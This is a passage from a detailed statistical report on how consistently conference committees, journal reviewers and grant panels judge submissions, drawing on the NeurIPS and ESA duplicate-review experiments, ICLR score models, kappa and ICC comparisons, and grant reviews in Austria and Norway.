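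One committee chose 29 papers as orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The 48 papers that only one committee chose are 5.4% of the 882. (The text of the paper gives 5.8%, which does not fit its own table but is consistent with the 3% advantage over chance in the chairs' earlier blog post, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, so it is probably a leftover.) Each committee rejected more than half of the other's spotlights, 13 of 25 in one case and 13 of 23 in the other. None of the six orals was also an oral at the other committee, but all six were accepted there as posters or spotlights.

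The flip rate can rise as committees become more selective, even if reviewers judge excellent papers as reliably as others. If the average scores from both committees follow a bell curve and have the correlation of 0.586 that Beygelzimer and colleagues measured, the flip rate would be about 49% when each committee accepts its top 22.7%, almost exactly what happened. With the same amount of noise in the scores, it would be about 74% when each accepts only its top 3.1%. Far more papers lie just below a very high cutoff than above it, so many of those that pass are good papers that also had lucky reviewer assignments, and they would need similar luck to pass with the other committee.

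The real flip rate for orals and spotlights was even higher. By this calculation, the committees should have agreed on about seven papers, but they agreed on three. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that people who choose papers for talks also consider how many participants a topic will interest, which may be more subjective than the scores. With so few papers, the difference could also be due to chance.

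The same thing happens with any rare label. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

Committees agree much more on the weakest submissions. In the ESA experiment, Bast called a paper a clear reject if at least one reviewer gave it the lowest score and none gave it a positive one. There were 20 such papers in one committee and 17 in the other, and in each case the other committee did not consider accepting any of them. She called a paper a clear accept if every reviewer gave it the top score. Of the nine papers that were clear accepts in one committee, the other rejected four.

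Bast gives the overlap between the ESA committees' accepted papers as 58%, a flip rate of 42%. According to the University of Freiburg page on the experiment, each committee accepted 11 papers, and 15 were accepted overall because one committee's approval was enough. That implies seven shared papers and a flip rate of 36%. One extra paper per committee could explain the difference, since seven shared papers out of 12 is an overlap of 58%. The experiment is too small to give a precise flip rate in any case. Bast thinks the results are probably as consistent as a computer science conference can get, since ESA is a close-knit community and both committees followed the same detailed procedure.

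The table above gives programme chairs a reason not to make a conference more selective, and a weaker reason to accept more papers. Raising the acceptance rate from 22.7% to 34.4% would lower the flip rate by eight points, but the flip rate of committees choosing at random would fall by the same proportion.

### Running the experiment

The committees should not know which papers have a duplicate. In 2014 the reviewers did not know, but the area chairs did. The duplicated papers had an acceptance rate of about 26%, compared with 23% for the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, though Cortes and Lawrence can't rule out that the area chairs were slightly kinder to papers in the experiment.

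In 2021 the chairs also hid the duplication from the area chairs. They gave the copies paper numbers from withdrawn submissions, so that no one would notice a batch of unusual numbers. The software prevented reviewers who joined late for one copy from seeing the other. The two copies of each paper also had different senior area chairs, who oversee several area chairs and help settle close decisions.

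Authors have to know that their paper is being reviewed twice, because they receive two sets of reviews and must answer both. The 2021 chairs emailed them the day before the reviews came out, asked them to keep the experiment secret, and told them to answer each set as if the other did not exist. In 50 cases, however, authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher score, and some told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only to that committee.

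This probably did little to inflate the disagreement, because only two of those 50 papers got into the conference and nearly all the others must have had two rejections, which count as agreement. The effect may have been larger among authors who answered both committees but took more trouble over one. Duplicated papers had an average acceptance rate of 22.7%, compared with 25.8% for the rest. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that the authors' behaviour explains the gap.

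The organisers also need a rule for papers that only one committee accepts, and should announce it before the authors reply. NeurIPS accepted such papers in both of its experiments. In 2021 it made an exception if the other committee had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a main result that the authors could not easily fix. The chairs rejected four papers for this reason. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the papers were accepted on conditions that both committees set. The rule let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected, raising the conference's acceptance rate from 24.6% to 25.6%.

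Accepting papers that only one committee approved is generous to authors, who might otherwise feel that the experiment had hurt their chances. It also gives them two chances of acceptance, which makes them less likely to withdraw. After the first reviews, authors outside the experiment were 45% more likely to withdraw than authors in it. If the rule had required both committees to accept, a random tenth of authors would have faced a much harder test than everybody else, and they probably wouldn't have tolerated it.

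The main drawback is the extra time it takes reviewers. At NeurIPS 2021, duplicating a tenth of the papers added about 10% to the committee's work, and the chairs had to recruit extra people at every level. Huang finds that papers that year had 3.9 reviews on average, so the experiment took roughly 3,400 extra reviews. If each review takes three hours, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume, that is about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

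A smaller sample saves time but quickly loses precision, especially for the flip rate, which depends on the number of acceptances. With results like those of 2021, a conference would have to duplicate about 300 papers to estimate the flip rate to within ten percentage points. A small conference would have to duplicate every submission, as ESA did, and would still get only a rough estimate.

### No repeat since 2021

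No venue seems to have repeated the experiment since 2021. In October 2026 Huang named only the two NeurIPS experiments as direct measurements, overlooking ESA. A month later, Arbuzov and colleagues wrote that NeurIPS had run the experiment twice and urged ICLR to do the same. In a new NeurIPS experiment, the organisers randomly decide which reviewers may consult a language model, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which reviewers had help. This may show whether the help improves reviews, but it doesn't test whether another committee would reach the same decision.

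The finding that growth had not made decisions noisier therefore applies only to a conference of about 9,000 submissions. ICLR 2027 had more than 40,000 papers under review. Arbuzov and colleagues used the public ratings to simulate a rerun of its decisions. In the simulation, 47% of the accepted papers were accepted again, compared with 32% if acceptance were random. No real second committee has judged the submissions.

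## Estimating noise from existing review records

Running a second committee at a large conference takes thousands of hours, but the scores from ordinary reviews are already on file. With a suitable statistical model, an analyst can use them to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the papers and how much from the reviewers. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Erratum for Fang and Casadevall, Research Funding*, credit an early analysis of this kind to Valen Johnson. In 2008 he used the scores that 14,041 reviewers gave to 18,959 grant proposals at the US National Institutes of Health, and estimated that reviewers' biases affected about a quarter of funding decisions.

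Noise is hard to estimate from existing records because each reviewer sees few papers and each paper has few reviewers. NeurIPS had 1,678 submissions and 1,474 reviewers in 2014, so a complete table of scores would have had about 2.5 million cells. The reviewers filled about 6,000 of them, or one in 400. A reviewer with a low average may be harsh or may have been assigned four weak papers.

### The NeurIPS 2014 score model

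The programme chairs wanted to correct for harsh and lenient reviewers before making decisions. Cortes and Lawrence describe the model they used:

score = paper + reviewer offset + remainder

The first term is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share. The offset is how generous or severe one reviewer is overall, and the remainder is everything else, such as a reviewer's particular liking for the paper.

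This equation has more unknown values than there are scores, because every score has its own remainder. Cortes and Lawrence therefore assumed that the papers' quality, the offsets and the remainders each follow a bell curve. They then had to estimate only the average score and the three variances.

We can estimate these variances from pairs of scores. For each pair, we subtract the conference average from both scores and multiply the two differences. If the scores come from two reviewers of the same paper, the average of these products estimates the variance between papers, because the paper is all the two scores have in common. If they come from one reviewer and two papers, it estimates the variance of the reviewers' offsets. The average squared difference between single scores and the conference average gives the total variance, and subtracting the other two variances leaves the remainder.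 NeurIPS had thousands of pairs of both kinds, so the estimates can be fairly precise even though we learn little about any one reviewer from four papers.

| Part of the score | Variance | Share of the total | Kind of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1.28 | 46% | Differences between papers |
| Reviewer offset | 0.24 | 9% | Level noise |
| Remainder | 1.27 | 46% | Pattern noise, including occasion noise |

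(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) On the conference's ten-point scale, the system noise is the square root of 0.24 + 1.27, or 1.23 points. Correcting perfectly for reviewers' severity would reduce it only to 1.13. The claim in *Noise* that most noise comes from judges' responses to particular cases was therefore right at this conference.

The same seems to be true of the 2023 Conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience, where 589 reviewers scored 527 abstracts. In *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review*, Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only 0.16 between two reviewers of the same abstract. They tried several adjustments for each reviewer's average score or use of the scale, and none raised the correlation to 0.19. Such adjustments are imprecise with about eight abstracts per reviewer, but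 they would probably have revealed a large amount of level noise.

Cortes and Lawrence say that half of a score is subjective. Their figure is 50% rather than 46% because they remove the offset before calculating it, which gives 1.27 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27).

### Checking the model against the two committees

The 2014 conference also had two committees judge 166 of the same papers, which allows a check of the model. After correction for severity, the model implies a correlation of 0.50 between two reviewers of one paper. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75. Each committee had at least three reviewers per paper, but the measured correlation between committee averages was 0.55, which is lower by 0.20, or about three times its standard error. Cortes and Lawrence consider the 0.55 consistent with the model's 0.50, but the 0.50 applies to single reviewers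 and the 0.55 to averages.

Their simulation of the decisions also overstates agreement. About 62% of the papers accepted by one simulated committee were also accepted by the other, compared with 51% in reality. That gap could be due to chance because so few papers were accepted, but chance is much less likely to explain the gap in the correlation, which uses all 166 papers.

Reviewers evidently agreed more with others on their own committee than with reviewers on the other committee. If we take both correlations at face value, reviewers on the same committee share 50% of the variance of a corrected score, but reviewers on different committees share only about 37%. The other 13% is agreement specific to one committee, perhaps because its members read each other's reviews and discussed the paper. The model includes this 13% in the variance between papers. Without it, the papers' share of the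 variance of an uncorrected score falls from 46% to about a third.

### What the estimates assume

The pair calculation works only if the two scores have nothing in common except the paper or the reviewer. If a reviewer bids for papers from an unusually strong subfield and gives all four of them high scores because they are good, the calculation attributes the high scores to a generous reviewer. If the conference's software sends a paper to three enthusiasts for its method, the calculation counts their shared enthusiasm as part of the paper's quality.

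Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, list four assumptions behind their estimate of noise at ICLR: reviewers judge independently, the steps on the rating scale are equal, reviewers are equally noisy about good and bad papers, and the assignment of reviewers is unrelated to how they will score. They acknowledge that ICLR violates the last assumption because reviewers bid for papers. They think this probably makes the estimate too low, since the bidders are experts and experts disagree less. That is plausible for the spread among a paper's reviewers, but bidding could distort estimates of reviewers' severity in either direction.

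The public ICLR records don't identify reviewers across papers, so an analyst can't use them to separate level noise from pattern noise. With other records that do identify reviewers, an analyst can compare even two reviewers who have no papers in common, as long as a third reviewed a paper with each of them.

### Ratings of published papers at H1 Connect

The assumption about which reviewers get which papers matters most when judges choose the papers themselves. On the website H1 Connect (formerly F1000Prime), invited specialists choose published papers in biology and medicine to recommend. They rate each paper "good", "very good" or "exceptional", and usually add tags such as "new finding" or "technical advance". *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 judges gave to 193,128 papers. The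 judges sign their ratings, so the researchers could track each judge's ratings across papers.

Their first model has the same three parts as the NeurIPS model. Differences in severity between judges accounted for 26% of the variation in ratings and differences between papers for 18%, leaving a remainder of 56%. When they added the journal to the model, the journal accounted for 5%, the papers' share fell to 10%, and the judges' share barely changed, at 25%.

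They then looked for pattern noise in the remainder. They condensed the twelve tags into six factors and gave each judge a personal weight for each factor. One judge might rate technical advances half a point above other papers, for example, while another rates them lower. In this full model, severity accounted for 11.5% of the variation and the personal weights for 49.5%, so judges accounted for 61% in all, compared with 7% for papers and journals together. Ward and colleagues conclude that the judges shaped the outcomes more than the papers did.

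A model with thousands of personal weights may fit patterns that arise by chance. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the factor scores at random among the ratings, keeping each set of scores together, and fitted the model again. The share attributed to the personal weights fell from 49% to 0.6%, which indicates that the link between a judge's tags and ratings is not due to chance.

The 61% is still probably much too high. Ward and colleagues report that the whole model accounts for 42% of the variation (a conditional *R*² of 0.42), but the shares for judges, papers and journals add up to 68%. Identifying judges' tastes should mainly have reduced the remainder, but the full model also cut the share for severity from 25% to 11.5% and the share for papers and journals from 15% to 7%. Both discrepancies would arise if the researchers added up the variances of the personal weights without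 allowing for how much the factor scores vary, because this would inflate the total. If the 42% and the other variances are right, the personal weights account for only about 7% of the variation, judges for a little over a quarter in total, and papers and journals for about 13%.

The personal weights are also hard to interpret, because the same person rates the paper and chooses its tags. A judge who uses "technical advance" as faint praise will seem to undervalue technical advances. The shuffling test can't detect this, since shuffling breaks the link between tag and rating whatever its cause. The tags clearly depend on the judge as well as the paper. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (Bornmann, 2014), an earlier study of the same website, included 14,476 papers with exactly two ratings, but its table lists only about 4,400 cases in which both judges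 gave a paper the same tag.

Even if the tags were perfectly objective, judges could have different weights without disagreeing. One judge may recommend only technical advances that transform a field, while another also recommends minor ones. Their ratings of technical advances would differ, but if both had to rate the same papers, they might agree on every one.

The estimate of severity has a similar weakness. There are 46,393 more ratings than papers, so at most 46,393 papers have more than one rating, and at least 76% of papers have exactly one. A judge who gives mostly "exceptional" ratings to papers that nobody else has rated may be generous, or may recommend only exceptional papers. The model assumes that judges do not differ in the quality of the papers they pick, so it counts selectiveness as generosity.

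Ward and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 76,400 ratings, keeping only papers with at least two judges and judges with at least two papers. The share attributed to severity fell, while the other shares hardly changed. They suggest that judges who had given only one rating distorted the original estimate, or that experienced judges have come to share a standard. Alternatively, some of the apparent severity may have come from judges' choice of papers, which the model can separate from severity better when judges rate the same papers.

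The 18% for papers is better supported, because Bornmann got a similar result by comparing judges directly. For papers with two ratings, he found an intraclass correlation of 0.21. The two judges gave the same rating to 51% of these papers, compared with about 43% expected by chance, and chose opposite ends of the scale for 5%. Judges can see earlier ratings before adding their own, so the ratings are not fully independent. Bornmann suggests that this may even encourage disagreement, if judges are more eager to comment on a paper when they disagree with an earlier rating.

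However, the 18% does not carry over to ordinary peer review. Every paper on the site has passed journal review and impressed at least one specialist, and the site does not publish negative ratings. The papers therefore differ less than a journal's submissions would, a problem known as range restriction. Ward and colleagues reply that some important assessments also cover only preselected work. For example, universities choose which work to submit to the UK's national assessment of university research.

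They also looked for bias and concluded that the problem is "noise, not bias". None of the characteristics they tested explained as much as 1% of the variation. Gender, which they inferred from names, changed a predicted rating by at most 0.07 points on the three-point scale. Judges rated papers from their own country only 0.06 points higher.

This conclusion goes too far. A bias that affects all papers equally adds nothing to the variation, however large it is. Judges may also be biased in choosing papers. A judge who overlooks work from little-known universities never rates it, so this bias doesn't appear in the data. The result does show that gender and country had little effect on the ratings once a judge had decided to recommend a paper.

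### Simulating second committees for ICLR

Huang used public scores to estimate how often a second committee would have reversed ICLR's decisions. The data cover 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025.

The first step is to model each reviewer's opinion on a continuous scale as a combination of the paper's quality and the reviewer's noise. The reported score depends on which of several cutoffs the opinion passes. This avoids assuming that the step from 5 to 6 means as much as the step from 6 to 8, and the cutoffs can change when the conference changes its scale. Under this model, paper quality accounted for 38% to 58% of the variation in reviewers' opinions, depending on the year.

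Next, Huang used 28,476 actual decisions to estimate how the average and the spread of a paper's scores affect its chance of acceptance. He then simulated two committees for each paper by drawing two sets of scores from the model, and counted how often their decisions differed. With the usual number of reviewers in each year (three until 2020, four from 2021), the simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of the papers.

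Huang checked the ICLR 2021 simulation against the real committees in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, using the same acceptance rate and leaving out withdrawn papers. With four reviewers per paper, the simulated committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers and the real ones on 26.6%, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. With three reviewers, the simulated figure was 24.0%, which is within the margin of error, but most of the NeurIPS papers with available reviews had at least four.

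An internal check had not revealed this. Huang took papers with at least four reviews, split four of the reviewers at random into two pairs, and applied the same decision rule to each pair. The pairs disagreed on 29.6% of papers, almost the same as the model's figure of 29.4% for committees of two. But all four reviewers had taken part in the same discussion, and the model had been fitted to the same scores.

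The gap may exist partly because the simulation uses a fixed cutoff, accepting every paper whose estimated chance of acceptance is at least 50%. When Huang instead accepted papers at random according to their estimated chances, so that a paper with a 60% chance got in six times out of ten, disagreement rose from 21.9% to 25.7%. This increase could account for nearly the whole gap, but the random method treats everything about a decision that the scores don't explain as luck. Some of it must reflect things that a second committee would also notice, such as an error in a proof.

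The other likely reason is that ICLR's public scores date from after the discussion. Suppose one committee's two reviewers first give a paper 3 and 8, then settle on 6 and 8 after talking. A second committee might start with the same scores and settle on 3 and 5. Each committee's final scores are fairly close, and a model fitted to only one committee's scores will attribute that agreement to the paper.

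Reviewers who change their ratings usually raise them. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) counts 10,728 raised ratings and 640 lowered ones among about 46,000 reviews for ICLR 2025. Arbuzov and colleagues found that the reviewers whose ratings were furthest below their colleagues' were the most likely to change them. Half of the ratings more than 2.5 points below the average of the paper's other reviewers were raised. *Paper Copilot* (2025), which tracks reviewing at AI conferences, shows that the gap between a paper's highest and lowest ratings narrowed most for papers chosen as talks and less for rejected papers. The changes therefore push accepted and rejected papers further apart, which increases the share of the variation in ratings that seems to come from the papers.

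Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a model to ICLR's ratings from before and after discussion. The final ratings from 2018 to 2025 gave paper shares of about 37% to 48%, close to Huang's for the same years. The first ratings from 2025 gave 22%, compared with Huang's 43% for that year. About half of the apparent agreement in 2025 therefore arose after the first reviews.

Some of that agreement may be well founded, because authors' replies can correct a reviewer's mistake. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who changed their scores as often as real ones in a similar position but learned nothing new about the paper from the replies. In the 2025 simulation, the correlation between two reviews still rose from 0.15 to 0.26, compared with 0.33 in reality. The selection became slightly worse, with the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% by simulated quality falling from 61.3%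 to 57.7%. Greater agreement after discussion is therefore weak evidence of better judgement.

Huang's check is also much better at detecting a model with too little noise than one with too much. When he set the paper share to 70%, disagreement fell to 11.5%, far from the experimental result. At 20%, it was 25.6%, which fits the experiment better than his own model does. Disagreement can't rise much above the level of random decisions, so once reviewers are fairly noisy, very different amounts of noise produce similar disagreement rates.

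Changes in which papers stay in the record can look like changes in noise. With two reviewers per paper, Huang's estimate of disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year from 2017 to 2025. That estimate excluded withdrawn papers, whose share of the data rose from zero to 25% over the same period. Most of these were weak papers on which two committees would have agreed. When Huang included them, the estimate rose by 0.21 points a year, which could easily be due to chance.

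### Why the shares for papers differ

| | NeurIPS 2014 | H1 Connect, first model | ICLR 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the data | All submissions | Published and recommended | Nearly all submissions |
| Ratings per paper | About 3.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Who decides what a judge reads | The conference | The judge | The conference, after bidding |
| Differences between papers | 46% | 18% | 38–58% |
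| Level noise | 9% | 26% | Not separable |
| Remainder | 46% | 56% | 42–62%, including level noise |

H1 Connect's judges rate papers that differ much less in quality than a conference's submissions, so their low figure does not show that they are worse than conference reviewers.

The two conference figures look similar partly because both include agreement that would not carry over to another committee. Removing that agreement leaves about a third for NeurIPS in 2014. ICLR's first ratings give 27% for 2023 and 22% for 2025.

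The ICLR figure is also for opinions on Huang's continuous scale, where the papers' share tends to be larger than in the actual scores. Rounding opinions to a few possible scores adds noise, because two nearly identical opinions can fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. For ICLR 2023, Huang puts the papers' share at 43%, while Zahorodnii and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between the recorded scores, although their data covered fewer of that year's papers.

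A conference can avoid several of these problems by saving each reviewer's first score before the reviewer sees any other scores, and by giving each reviewer a code number that stays the same across papers. It should also keep withdrawn papers in the data and record which reviewers bid for which papers. If it chose one of each paper's reviewers at random from those qualified, an analyst could test how much bidding affects the scores.

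## Reviewer agreement across fields

Studies of reviewer agreement at journals go back to the 1960s. They usually report the ICC for scores and Cohen's kappa for verdicts. Both coefficients have a maximum of 1, but a higher value in chemistry than in sociology would not necessarily mean that chemistry reviewers agree more. The ICC also depends on how much the submissions differ, and kappa also depends on how many of them the reviewers reject.

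### Cohen's kappa

Suppose reviewers A and B judge the same 100 manuscripts for a journal, and each accepts half of them.

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 40 | 10 |
| A rejects | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 manuscripts. If each had accepted 50 at random, they would have agreed on about 50. Kappa measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the reviewers have closed:

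kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree as often as they would by chance, and a negative kappa means they agree less often than that.

At a more selective journal, A and B each accept only 15 manuscripts out of 100.

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 5 | 10 |
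| A rejects | 10 | 75 |

The selective journal's two reviewers also agree on 80 of 100 manuscripts, but two reviewers who each reject 85% at random would agree on most manuscripts anyway. Chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.22. Both journals could accurately report 80% agreement, although chance alone would produce nearly that much at the selective journal.

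Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it doesn't make venues with different rejection rates fully comparable. The average scores of the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 correlated at 0.586. For these scores, the same bell-curve calculation that gave flip rates of 49% and 74% would give a kappa of about 0.37 if each committee accepted 22.7% of the papers and 0.24 if each accepted 3.1%.

Some researchers prefer other coefficients to kappa when one verdict dominates. *Inter-rater reliability and validity of peer reviews in an interdisciplinary field* (2017) calls kappa unreliable in such cases and cites a general medical journal where Baethge and colleagues found a kappa of 0.16 but a value of 0.63 on another coefficient, AC1. The AC1 value is less impressive than it looks. If both reviewers gave each verdict at the same rate, the two coefficients together imply that they agreed on about 74%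 of the manuscripts and gave the same verdict about four times in five. Reviewers who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on 69% of manuscripts, but AC1 puts chance agreement at only 31%. Random verdicts would therefore get an AC1 of 0.56, close to the 0.63 found at the journal.

The rejection rate also affects claims about what reviewers agree on. In an influential 1991 review, the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti concluded that grant reviewers agree much more about which proposals are unworthy of support than about which deserve it. He saw the same pattern at journals in broad fields such as social psychology and general medicine. In specialised fields such as nuclear physics, he thought reviewers agreed more about acceptance. But the broad journals also rejected far more of their submissions than the specialised ones.

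At the selective journal in the example, when one reviewer accepts a manuscript, the other also accepts it in 33% of cases. When one rejects it, the other also rejects it in 88% of cases. Random verdicts would give 15% and 85%, so in both cases agreement is 22% of the way from chance to perfect. This chance-corrected figure is always the same for acceptances and rejections when there are two possible verdicts and the reviewers are equally strict. The difference between 33% and 88% therefore reflects only the rejection rate, not better agreement about bad papers.

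*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a very similar pattern for grant applications. Pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict, fundable or not, on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Their scores, however, were further apart for the poorer applications. The scale ran from 1.0 (best) to 5.0, with a hypothetical funding cutoff at 2.0, so reviewers who gave an application 3.0 and 4.0 agreed that it was not fundable even though their scores differed by a whole point. The same data therefore show more agreement about weak applications if agreement is measured by verdicts, and less if it is measured by scores.

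### Forty-eight studies of journal reviewing

The value of 0.34 that Arbuzov used for a single journal reviewer comes from the first meta-analysis of the subject, *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010). They found 84 studies published between 1966 and 2008 and could use 48, which supplied 70 coefficients based on 19,443 manuscripts. Forty-four of the coefficients, including nine ordinary correlations, gave a mean ICC of 0.34 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.39). The other 26 were kappas, with a mean of 0.17 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.21).

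The two averages indicate nearly the same level of agreement, even though the average kappa is half the average correlation. If two reviewers' opinions are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.34, and each reviewer turns that opinion into a verdict to accept or reject, kappa will be about 0.22 when they accept half the manuscripts and 0.19 when they accept a fifth.

Bornmann and colleagues make the common mistake of explaining the kappa of 0.17 as agreement on 17% more of the manuscripts than chance would predict. At the selective journal above, where chance agreement is 74.5%, a kappa of 0.17 would mean agreement on 79 out of 100 manuscripts, only about four more than by chance.

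The ICCs differed between studies much more than sampling error could explain. Bornmann and colleagues tested seven possible reasons: the number of manuscripts, the type of coefficient, the discipline, whether reviewers judged papers or abstracts, the period, whether authors' names were hidden, and the rating scale. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Studies with more manuscripts found lower reliability, and so did studies that described their rating scale. Together, these two features accounted for most of the differences between studies.

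Bornmann and colleagues conclude that low reliability coefficients deserve more trust than high ones. Small studies can produce high or low coefficients by chance, but the researchers suspect that journals publish small studies only if their coefficients are high, and publish large studies even if their coefficients are low. They estimate that reliability falls from 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in a study of 500, though the coefficients they print imply a larger fall, to about 0.30. They also take a missing description of the rating scale as a sign of careless work.

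The argument about size is plausible, and a second result in the same analysis supports it. When Bornmann and colleagues assumed that all the studies measured the same true reliability, which gives large studies much more weight, the mean fell from 0.34 to 0.23. Small studies may also come from small journals whose reviewers think alike, so their high figures could be correct. Either way, 0.34 is probably too high for a large journal. The argument about rating scales is much weaker, because only four of the 44 coefficients came from studies that did not describe the scale.

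This meta-analysis has too little data to show whether reviewer agreement differs between the natural and social sciences. Only seven of the coefficients came from the natural sciences, compared with 23 from the social sciences. If the mean ICC is about 0.33 in the social sciences, the mean in the natural sciences could be anywhere from roughly 0.19 to 0.45, given the margin of error. Even so, people often cite the meta-analysis as evidence that reviewers in the natural sciences agree no better than those in the social sciences. Bornmann and colleagues also interpret it this way, and link it to the sociologist Stephen Cole's view that all disciplines lack consensus at the research frontier. The data are even less informative about whether hiding authors' names from reviewers affects agreement, since only three coefficients came from journals known to do so.

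A later synthesis, *A Further Discussion on the Reliability of Manuscript Peer Review* (Wang, 2024), did find differences. It pooled 49 studies published between 1974 and 2022. Average reliability had hardly changed, at 0.36 for the ICC and 0.19 for kappa, but reliability varied significantly with discipline, whether authors' names were hidden, the kind of submission and the acceptance rate. Wang tested ten factors on both coefficients, and the same factor could affect each quite differently. Some of these effects may be due to chance, since twenty tests will produce about one false positive on average at the usual threshold. An effect of the acceptance rate on kappa would not be surprising, because kappa tends to fall as acceptances become rarer even if reviewers judge equally well.

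### Grant proposals in different disciplines

Data from a funder that rates all disciplines on one scale allow a better comparison between fields. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals made from 1999 to 2009 to the Austrian Science Fund, the country's main funder of basic research. Reviewers rated each proposal from 0 to 100. The ICC for one reviewer was 0.26 overall, and ranged from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities.

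An ICC depends on both how much the reviewers disagree and how much the proposals differ, which may explain why humanities scholars, surprisingly, appear to agree most. We can separate these two effects using the variances that Mutz and colleagues report. The ICCs below come from a model that also lets the spread of ratings vary by field, so they differ slightly from the simple ones.

| Field | ICC, one reviewer | Differences between proposals (points) | Noise (points) |
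|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 0.34 | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| Social sciences | 0.23 | 8.4 | 15.6 |
| Natural sciences | 0.21 | 6.0 | 11.6 |
| Biosciences | 0.15 | 5.3 | 12.7 |

Reviewers in the humanities and the biosciences were about equally noisy, but the humanities ICC is more than twice as high because the proposals there differed more in their ratings. Social scientists disagreed much more than natural scientists, but the ICCs for the two fields are almost the same because social science proposals also differed more. ICCs alone therefore don't show which field's reviewers are noisier. The low bioscience ICC still matters to the funder, because the same noise affects funding decisions more when proposals have similar ratings, so Mutz and colleagues suggest using three or four reviewers for each bioscience proposal.

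A much larger study seems to contradict the Austrian one. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders, all scored from 1 to 7. They had registered their predictions in advance and expected less disagreement in the humanities than in the natural sciences, as in Austria. Instead, reviewers disagreed most in the humanities and least in mathematics and the natural sciences.

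Much of this conflict arises because the studies measured noise differently. Hesselberg and colleagues used the average deviation, which is how far a reviewer's score typically lies from the mean score for the same application. Like noise in points, it does not depend on how much the applications differ. By these measures, the natural sciences had the least noise in both countries. The humanities were less noisy than the social sciences in Austria but slightly noisier in Norway. The Norwegian differences are small. The gap between the humanities and the natural sciences is 0.07 points on the seven-point scale, or 13% of the average deviation of 0.57. Nearly all the comparisons between fields come from one funder, the Research Council of Norway, so they may reflect how its humanities panels work.

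The Norwegian study also suggests that level noise is small. When Hesselberg and colleagues put each reviewer's scores on a common scale, which removes severity, disagreement fell by only 1.5%. This fits the NeurIPS result that most noise comes from responses to particular papers. Hesselberg and colleagues also conclude that severity matters little because they attribute only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to lasting differences between reviewers. This is less convincing, because the 3.1% reflects how much reviewers differ in their typical distance from the average rather than in severity, and a very harsh reviewer and a very generous one can both be two points away.

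Nearly all data on reviewer agreement come from agencies where each reviewer sees only a few of the proposals. In 2006 Nancy Mayo and colleagues had all eleven reviewers in a small competition at a university medical centre rank all 32 applications, so they could check what would have happened under the usual procedure of two main reviewers per application. The two methods agreed poorly about which projects to fund, with a kappa of 0.36. The top-rated project in one part of the competition would have missed the cutoff with 9% of the possible pairs of reviewers, and the top-rated project in the other part with 35%. The trial was small, but it measured directly how much a decision depended on the choice of reviewers, which most reliability studies do not.

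Agreement was far higher in an Australian trial that paid a few expert readers to assess all the proposals in their subfield (Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond, described by Bornmann and colleagues). The average rating of 4.3 readers had a reliability of 0.88, which corresponds to 0.63 for one reader. But these figures are for ratings of the applicants, not the proposals, and readers may find it easier to agree about an applicant's track record than about a proposal.

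### Reviewers who know the subject

At the interdisciplinary conference, 130 reviewers wrote 443 reviews of 145 submissions, some from their own discipline and some from others. Agreement was poor whether or not the reviewers shared the submission's discipline, and the difference was not significant. With so few submissions, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The reviewers knew that others could read their evaluations, which might have encouraged them to conform but evidently had little effect.

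Reviewers with more expertise did not agree more in either grant study. In the study of reviewer expertise, pairs of more expert reviewers agreed about fundability as often as less expert pairs, and their scores were slightly further apart. In Norway, reviewers whom a funder had chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than others. Hesselberg and colleagues, who had predicted less disagreement, suggest that specialists notice more issues on which informed people differ, or that funders call in specialists for the most complicated applications. Nobody assigned the reviewers at random, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The findings still cast doubt on Tang and colleagues' assumption about ICLR that experts disagree less.

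### Range restriction

The four Norwegian funders show how misleading a low ICC can be.

| Funder | Average deviation (points) | Spread of all scores (points) | ICC, one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavli Trust | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0.26 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.66 | 1.11 | 0.29 |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.56 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.18 |

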